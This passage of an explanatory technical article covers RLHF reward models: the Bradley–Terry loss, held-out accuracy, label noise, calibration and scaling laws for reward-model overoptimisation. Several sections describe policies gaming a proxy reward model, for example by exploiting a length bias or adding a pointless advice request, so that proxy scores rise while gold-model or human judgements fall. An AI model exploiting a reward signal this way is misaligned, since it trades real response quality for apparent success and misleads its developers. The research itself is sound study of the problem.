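# Reward-model accuracy on held-out human preferences, and what ensembles change

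## What a reward model learns and how it is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses. They then use its scores in place of human judgements while they train a language model, because people cannot read every response the language model produces during training. Researchers call this language model the policy and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows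 requests.

The usual measure of a reward model's quality is its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons excluded from its training on which it scores the human-preferred response higher. What the scores mean and how the policy uses them determine both whether high accuracy leads to a good policy and what developers gain by combining several reward models into an ensemble.

### From a human choice to a training example

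One post in the Reddit data is from a 20-year-old who has his first date the next day, at the beach, and wants to know what to bring and do there. Stiennon and colleagues print two machine-written summaries of it. The first mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. The second mentions that this is his first ever date, that the two will cycle to the beach and that he is nervous. Labellers are instructed to judge how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot see it. Suppose a labeller picks the second summary. The training example then consists of the post (x), the preferred summary (y₁) and the rejected one (y₂). Training does not use the labeller's reasons or the strength of the preference.

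Collecting pairs one at a time is slow, so Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. Each response appears in several pairs, and a reward model trained on all the pairs shuffled into one large dataset overfitted after a single pass. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step prevented the overfitting and raised accuracy on validation data.

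To make a reward model, builders start with a language model that has already learned to write responses. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Most of what the reward model can recognise in a text therefore comes from its pretraining, and training on the comparisons then adjusts the model.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the loss

To turn scores into predictions about people, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

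P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One response's score minus the other's is the logarithm of the predicted odds that people will choose the one over the other. If the reward model gives the second beach summary 1.4 and the first 0.4, the difference is 1, so the odds are e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1) and the predicted probability that a labeller picks the second summary is about 73%.

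Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with y₁ the response the person preferred.

| Score gap in favour of the preferred response | Predicted probability of the human choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
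| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss falls more and more slowly as the gap widens, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further influence on the loss, while pairs ordered wrongly have the most. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 3 both count as one correct answer.

The formula assumes that one score per response can account for every labeller's choices. When labellers split evenly over a pair, the model's best fit is to give both responses the same score, whether the two are equally good or half the labellers firmly prefer one and half the other.

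### The free constant in the scores

Only differences between scores enter the loss, and both scores in a difference belong to the same prompt. Take any reward model r and define a second one by

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x),

where C(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. Then r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), because C(x) cancels. With a constant of 100, the beach summaries score 101.4 and 100.4, the gap is still 1 and the loss still 0.31. No quantity of comparison data can distinguish the two models. A score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show that the first response is the better of the two. The scale, by contrast, is not free: doubling every score turns the gap of 1 into 2 and the prediction of 73% into 88%.

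Researchers commonly set the overall zero of the scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0, and Ouyang and colleagues do the same with their labellers' demonstrations. This shift does not change the separate constant for each prompt. Those constants do no harm when a single reward model compares answers to a single prompt, but they matter when scores from several models are combined. If one model's scores on some prompt are 100 points lower than another's, the minimum of the two is the first model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, a study of reward-model ensembles, therefore add a small penalty to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two answers' scores in each pair towards zero.

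### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so neither the free constant nor any stretching of the scale affects the result.

Selection nevertheless changes which responses come out, and researchers measure the size of that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimised policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is the average, over responses drawn from π, of ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would rarely have written. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling the standard formula is

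KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If u is the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response, the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1) at u, and a single draw has density 1. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore n·u^(n−1). Its average logarithm over best-of-n draws is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the result is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

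For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives about 5.9 nats. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers present it as an equality. Its counterexample is a policy with only two possible outputs, equally likely, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and rises without limit. The calculation above fails here because it assumes that no two draws are the same. If no single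 response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition at moderate n, unlike one-word answers.

### PPO and the KL penalty

The second use changes the policy, for example through proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested this algorithm on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO then raises the probability of choices that led to higher scores than expected and lowers the probability of choices that led to lower ones. To limit how much the policy changes in one round, PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each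 choice. Once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that improves the training objective, moving it further brings no additional improvement in that objective.

Clipping compares the policy with its own recent version, so many small rounds can still carry it a long way from where it began. RLHF adds a separate restraint that refers to the starting policy. In place of the bare score, PPO maximises

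R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

and the average of the second term is β times the KL divergence. With β = 0.1, a response that has become about 150 times as probable as it was at the start (a log ratio of 5) loses half a point. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve the most trust.

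Beirami and colleagues restate the ideal solution of this penalised problem, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). The constant C(x) drops out, as it does in best-of-n sampling, because it multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, but the sizes of the gaps between scores still affect the policy. At β = 0.1, a reward model that overrates one response by half a point multiplies its odds against the others by e⁵, again about 150, and it can do so while ordering every held-out pair correctly. PPO only approximates this solution, but the solution's dependence on the size of scores is one reason why the share of correctly ordered pairs can be an incomplete guide to the resulting policy.

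KL divergence is a fair measure of how much one method has optimised, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation.

### Agreement, proxy reward and human opinion

Held-out accuracy, proxy reward and human preference for the optimised policy are easy to confuse. Held-out accuracy is how often a reward model agrees with choices people have already made between existing responses. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and found that the models predicted the choices of those labellers 72.4% of the time and the choices of the excluded group 69.6% of the time. The proxy reward is the average score that a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs, used as a stand-in for human approval.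 An optimiser that works properly raises this score whether or not the responses get better. Measuring human preference for the optimised policy requires new judgements on new responses. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, which nobody could have calculated from the 72.4% accuracy.

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy is optimised so strongly against a reward model that people like its outputs less, even though the reward model predicts they will like them more. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies more and more strongly against an early reward model, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model still predicted improvement.

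Collecting new human judgements at every stage of such an experiment is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treat its score, called the gold reward, as the truth. The large model labels 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn from 90% of those labels. The experimenters then optimise a policy against a small model and track the gold reward as they do so. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adopted this design to study ensembles. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses it, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The design lets researchers measure the gold reward at any point, but because the gold model is itself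 a neural network, the results cannot show problems that people would object to and it overlooks.

### Reward models beside checkers and rubrics

Researchers now use learned reward models alongside other sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer directly, and Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, credit such verifiable rewards with advances in both fields. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers and no checker for overall quality, so researchers increasingly write a rubric, a list of separate requirements. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies rubrics to feedback on essays, a language model marks each requirement as met or not met, and the reward weights the requirements by importance. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric score, a global quality score and code that checks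 hard constraints, without human preference labels or a separately trained reward model.

Reward models still have a wide range of uses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper from the Allen Institute for AI, lists RLHF, filtering training data and selecting among sampled answers. It also notes reports that simpler methods, which train the policy directly on preferences, work better in many cases. Using a rubric does not remove the gap between the reward and actual response quality. *HarnessRL* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric rewards that become spurious during training, so that higher scores no longer go with better responses. These research papers do not establish what mix of rewards any commercial laboratory relies on.

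## How agreement with held-out preferences is computed, and what limits it

### The accuracy formula and ties

Suppose a test set holds n comparisons, each with a prompt x, the response y⁺ that a person preferred and the response y⁻ that the person rejected. Held-out accuracy is a simple count:

accuracy = (number of comparisons in which r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / n.

Random guessing gives 50% on average. Neither the free constant C(x) nor the scale of the scores affects the count.

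*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses this strict inequality, which counts two equal scores as a mistake. A model that gave every response the same score would have an accuracy of 0%, although it is no worse than guessing at random. Counting each tie as half correct would raise its accuracy to 50%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the sign of the score difference with the sign of the true difference in quality, so equal scores are correct when the two responses are equally good. Neural networks rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so the treatment of ties seldom changes a published figure.

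How researchers handle ties in the human labels has more effect. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic let crowdworkers state how strongly they preferred a response and dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference. Stiennon and colleagues chose among their reward models using only the validation labels that labellers had given with high confidence. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them, tested models only on pairs in which the participant had called one response "much better". These filters remove close calls, which are the hardest comparisons to predict, so accuracy on the remaining pairs will usually be higher than on all the pairs a policy might produce.

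### Keeping test data apart from training data

Builders split comparisons into training and test sets by prompt, so that all comparisons for one prompt go to the same set. When a labeller ranks nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight of the 36 comparisons. A random split would put the same response in both sets, and the reward model could do well on the test by memorising it. Stiennon and colleagues set aside about 5% of their 123,169 Reddit posts in this way. For dialogue data, it makes sense to split by whole conversation, because the prompt for each later turn contains the earlier turns.

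Test data can also leak through the choice of model. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on a development portion of the validation set. The chosen model's accuracy on that portion partly reflects luck, so an unbiased estimate needs comparisons that weren't used to choose the model.

After a careful split, the test comparisons still resemble the training comparisons in almost everything except the particular prompts. The prompts come from the same source, the same language models wrote the responses, and the same pool of people judged them under the same instructions. Researchers call such test data in-distribution. Accuracy on it estimates how well the reward model would do on more comparisons of the same kind, but the estimate may not hold for other kinds.

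Stiennon and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on Reddit posts and measured how often it agreed with labellers on different pairs of summaries. It agreed on 69.7% of pairs that a supervised policy wrote for Reddit posts, 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, and 62.3% of pairs written by a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Labellers also agreed with one another less often on the reinforcement-learning policy's pairs (60.4%, against 70.8% for the supervised policy's). Two summaries from one well-trained policy are harder for both people and models to tell apart, so a fall in accuracy on new data needs to be compared with the human agreement rate on the same data. RLHF depends on the reward model's accuracy on the outputs of the policy being trained, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on other models' outputs may mislead.

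### Sampling error

A different test set of the same size would have given a slightly different accuracy. If the n comparisons are independent and the true accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.7 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.21/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about ±2.8 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many comparisons. The two main parts of the Anthropic researchers' dataset hold about 140,000 comparisons. Their standard split reserves 5% for testing, about 7,000, which gives a margin of roughly ±1.1 points at p = 0.7.

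Published margins of error do not all mean the same thing. Stiennon and colleagues report one standard error, so their lowest figure for a reward model on Reddit summaries, 57.4% ± 2.0%, has a 95% interval of about ±3.9 points. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports 64.84% ± 1.63% for a model of about the same size trained on the same feedback. The higher figure does not show that the newer model is better, because the two models were tested on different subsets.

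Comparisons that share a prompt are not independent, since one badly misjudged response can cause several errors. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With 36 comparisons per prompt, a test set of 1,000 covers only about 28 prompts. Even a correlation of 0.1 then multiplies the variance by 4.5 and widens the margin of error from ±2.8 to ±6.0 points.

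When two reward models are scored on the same comparisons, any difference in their accuracy comes from the comparisons that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose there are 100 of these among 1,000, and the first model is right on 60. Its accuracy is 2 points higher, with a 95% margin of about ±2.0 points, so the difference is on the border of what chance could produce. If each model were scored on a separate set of 1,000 comparisons, the margin would be about ±4 points.

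### How often people agree with each other

A larger test set reduces sampling error but not disagreement among the people who label it. Researchers measure this disagreement by giving two people the same comparisons and counting how often they choose the same response.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. According to the paper's appendix, pairs of labellers agreed on 38% of items when choosing the most positive continuation of a story, and on 46% when choosing the best summary of a Reddit post. Pairs of the paper's authors agreed on 62% and 61%, respectively. (The main text instead gives the 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and labellers.) These percentages cannot be compared directly with figures for choices between two responses,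 where random choices would agree half the time.

Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers choosing between two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. The comparisons with the most researcher labels were all between summaries from one small supervised policy. On these, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons first. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from one reader noticing details that another missed, though discussion may also produce conformity.

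The Anthropic researchers largely let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and did not select workers by agreement. They later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 test comparisons and agreed on about 63% of them. Coste and colleagues report that earlier studies found agreement of 60–75%, but this range is a rough guide at best because one of the studies they cite, by Ziegler and colleagues, had people choose among four options.

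Agreement is not consistently higher in newer datasets. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data with language models, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 items, with "tie" as a permitted answer. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their own comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% where the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% where it had been "slightly better". With so few cases, the margin of error on the 68.0% is more than ±10 points, but the result suggests that individuals are often inconsistent in their own choices.

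### The ceiling set by label noise

A simple model turns an agreement rate into a limit on accuracy. Assume that each comparison has one underlying right answer, and that every annotator gives it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right, which has probability q², or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². The agreement rate A is therefore

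A = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2 when q is at least one half.

Agreement of 75% gives q = (1 + √0.5)/2, or about 0.854. A reward model that identified the underlying answer every time would still match a new annotator's label only when that annotator was right, so its measured accuracy would be about 85%. A model that finds the underlying answer with probability a, and whose errors are independent of the annotator's, matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

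expected accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

For a = 0.9, this is 0.768 + 0.015, or about 78%. The last column of the table gives the value of a that the same equation implies for a measured accuracy of 70%.

| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling (q) | Measured accuracy of a model with a = 0.9 | Value of a for a model measured at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 68% | 0.95 |
| 63% | 75% | 70% | 0.89 |
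| 72% | 83% | 77% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 85% | 78% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 89% | 81% | 0.76 |

A measured accuracy of 70% can come from an excellent reward model tested on very noisy labels or a mediocre one tested on cleaner labels. Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. When two annotators agree 75% of the time, raising a model's accuracy against the correct labels from 80% to 90% raises its measured accuracy by only 7 points.

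The ceiling is higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, though people often confuse the two. If a reward model agrees with annotators as often as they agree with each other, the equations give a = q, which means the model is as reliable as one annotator. A vote among several annotators can be more reliable still. On pairs from a small supervised policy, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers 70.8% of the time, labellers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time, and the majority choice of at least three labellers agreed with another labeller 74.4% of the time. The noise model predicts the last figure well. Agreement of 68.6% implies q = 0.805, so a majority of three labellers should be right 90% of the time and agree with another labeller 74.4% of the time. The match is partly luck, because the observed figure has a standard error of 2 points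 and some votes included more than three labellers.

Testing against a majority vote removes some of the label noise and raises the accuracy ceiling. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two people agreed 56.0% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 67% for single labels under the formula. A language model nevertheless matched the human majority on 72.0% of pairs. Accuracies on single labels and on majority labels are therefore not comparable.

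Confusing disagreement with error can also distort experiments. Coste and colleagues note that annotators often disagree about 25% of the time, and they flip 25% of the training labels to simulate this. But if two annotators disagree 25% of the time, each is wrong only about 15% of the time. Flipping 25% of the labels simulates two annotators who agree 62.5% of the time. That is noisier than 75% agreement, though still within their 60–75% range for agreement.

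### Where the noise model fails

The formula wrongly assumes that all comparisons are equally noisy. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two comparisons from the Stiennon data. In one, 11 people chose each summary, and in the other everyone chose the same one. Suppose half of a test set is like the first comparison and half like the second. Two annotators then agree 75% of the time, as in the worked example, but the best possible reward model scores 75% rather than the 85% the formula gives, because no model can predict the even splits better than chance. For any mixture of easy and hard comparisons, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the formula's value. Locating it requires several labels per comparison, and most datasets have only one.

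Annotators' errors are not independent. The Anthropic researchers found that crowdworkers, who did little fact-checking, often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their labellers checked summaries mainly for copied sentences, because copying is quick to verify. Shared habits like these raise the agreement rate between annotators, and therefore the accuracy ceiling calculated from it. A reward model that learns these habits also becomes more accurate at predicting held-out preferences.

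The most serious failure occurs when there is no single right answer. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a short answer, 40% always prefer a detailed one, and nobody ever makes a slip. Two annotators picked at random agree 52% of the time. The formula gives q = 0.6, and 60% is the best that a model with one score per response can do. But none of the remaining 40% is noise, and a model that knew which kind of reader was asking could score 100%. Collecting more votes and keeping the majority would make the test look cleaner by removing the minority's preference. The result also depends on who the annotators are. A reward model that always favours short answers would score 60% here, but 90% if nine out of ten annotators preferred them.

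It therefore matters who the annotators are. Of the labellers who answered Stiennon and colleagues' voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was over 60. When the Anthropic researchers began choosing which crowdworkers to keep, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data collected so far. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were only about 3 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers outside their training group, but all of those labellers came from one hired and instructed pool, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict other people's preferences.

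*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large effort to clean preference data. When people relabelled the project's human-verified comparisons without help from language models, they reproduced at most 81% of the labels. The paper concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal, and questions whether one reward model can represent them all. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the fraction of annotators who preferred each response instead of reducing it to one label. This requires at least two judgements per comparison. In one of the datasets it uses, most comparisons had only one and were excluded.

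### Errors that an average conceals

Accuracy gives every comparison equal weight, so it does not distinguish scattered mistakes from a consistent bias. Stiennon and colleagues looked for biases by asking people to improve existing summaries and then checking whether the reward model preferred the improved version. The larger model preferred it 83.7% of the time, close to the 85.6% for human judges who did not know which version was which. When the improvement made the summary longer, the rates were almost equal, at 89.2% for the model and 88.6% for people. When it made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people. This preference for length barely shows in the overall rates.

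The same researchers also deliberately worsened summaries by adding the sentence "What should I do?" when the story's writer was not asking for advice. The larger reward model scored the original summary higher in 74.5% of cases, but the smaller one did so in only 34.3%, so it usually rewarded the pointless addition. On ordinary supervised pairs, the two models' accuracies differ by only 2 to 5 points. Few ordinary pairs test this weakness, but an optimised policy could learn to add the sentence every time.

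Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the model was in its mistakes. The Anthropic researchers' largest model scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, above a reported human average of 75%. Its three confident mistakes all had the same form. In the worst, which involved a question about American presidential elections, the model strongly preferred a fluent answer with subtle errors to one that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. It may have failed because people wrote these responses, while it had trained only on machine-written ones.

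### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if the probabilities implied by its score gaps come true at the stated rate, so that people choose the favoured response in about 80% of the cases to which the model gives 80%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average departure from this. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability and computes

ECE = Σ (share of comparisons in the bin) × |observed frequency − average predicted probability|,

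where the sum runs over the bins. Take 1,000 comparisons in three bins:

| Predicted probability of the favoured response | Comparisons | People chose it | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 58% | 2 points | 1.0 |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 15 points | 3.0 |

The model's accuracy is 66% and its ECE is 7 percentage points. It is overconfident, especially in its most confident predictions. Halving all its scores changes the three predictions to about 55%, 67% and 81% and reduces the ECE to under 3 points. Doubling the scores raises the ECE to about 17 points. Neither change affects accuracy, because the order within each pair stays the same.

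Preference datasets list the preferred response first, so if an evaluator bins comparisons by the predicted probability that the first response is preferred, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a reversed copy of every comparison with the opposite label. In the example above, the reversed copies form mirror-image bins with the same gaps, so the ECE is still 7 points.

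A reward model can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing between responses. For example, a model that predicts 50% for every comparison has an ECE of zero on the doubled test set. Label noise also limits how confident predictions should be. If annotators give the underlying answer 85% of the time, a reward model certain of that answer should still predict an 85% chance that they choose it.

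The Anthropic researchers checked calibration because they were about to use the scores as rewards. They enlarged the test share from 5% to 35% of the data so that each calibration bin would have enough comparisons. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The researchers trusted this result only for responses like those in the training data and for scores within the range they had tested. Accuracy was lower when both responses had high scores, and an improving policy produces more and more of these comparisons.

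## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model

If a reward model overrates some kind of response, a policy optimised against it learns to produce more of that kind, and the proxy reward rises. To find out how much of the rise reflects better responses, researchers need a second measurement that was not used in the optimisation. Most studies get it from another reward model.

### The gold-model experiment step by step

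Gao and colleagues use a gold model from the InstructGPT project to label training pairs for their smaller proxy models. The gold model was trained on human comparisons, but people play no further part in the experiment. It always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, so its labels are consistent with one another, unlike those of human annotators.

The experimenters next optimise a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. Most of the PPO runs have no KL penalty. The proxy and the gold model both score the policy's responses, and the experimenters plot the two scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy. They shift each model's scores so the starting policy averages zero, and rescale the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

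One of the prompts is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy selects "A sponge", which scores 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, it selects a description of a tornado, which scores 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With n = 30,000, it selects a definition of a pothole, which scores 0.95 and 0.55. On a single prompt, the gold score varies erratically with n. Averaged over many prompts, it rises smoothly and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

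### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measure the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a reason for the square root. KL divergence has its minimum of zero at the starting policy, so a small change of size ε raises it in proportion to ε². The starting policy is not at a peak of the reward, so the same change moves the average reward in proportion to ε. The reward should therefore grow roughly in proportion to √KL at first. The Anthropic researchers found that reward-model scores rose nearly linearly with √KL during training.

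The gold reward bends away from the straight line. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for each method:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gold reward, α governs how fast it rises and β how fast the gains erode. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero. The peak reward is α²/(4β) = 1.25, and the curve returns to zero at d = α/β = 5.

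| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these values, 16 samples achieve nearly 80% of the greatest possible gain. Going far past the peak, from 1,400 samples to 60,000, loses less than 0.1, and nobody could draw enough samples to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

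The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at d = 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20) and returns to zero at d = 12.2 (about 150). The coefficients of the two formulas are not comparable. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula still predicted the gold reward well. They tested the reinforcement-learning formula less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of runs they had already seen and extrapolating to the rest. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, the only one of the two rewards that a developer sees in ordinary training.

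The second formula also describes overoptimisation in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### What moves the peak

A larger proxy allows more optimisation before the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons each. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and β again fell. In the illustrative best-of-n curve, halving β to 0.1 would move the peak from d = 2.5 to d = 5 and double its height.

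More training data also helped, though the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 of guessing, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

Aouad and colleagues looked for the missing law relating gold reward to data volume, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. This peak closely followed a + b√(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, a formula with ln M in place of √(ln M) fitted almost equally well, but growth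 in proportion to M or √M fitted badly. The accompanying theory suggests that the KL divergence a policy can usefully reach grows with ln M, so ten times the data would justify about 2.3 more nats. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

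Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimise sooner. It started better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence. It made the policy stop moving away from its starting point earlier, much as ending the training early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

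Replacing the reward model during training is another way to delay the decline. Suppose developers split the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning formula gives

R = k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The gain from k rounds over a single round is βd ln k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

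The Anthropic researchers tried such retraining with human raters. They trained one policy on their original comparisons and another on an equally large mixture that included comparisons of responses from already optimised policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The newer comparisons were harder to predict. A reward model trained on all the data was 74% accurate on the original comparisons, 70% on comparisons of responses picked by best-of-n sampling and 67% on comparisons of responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

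### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

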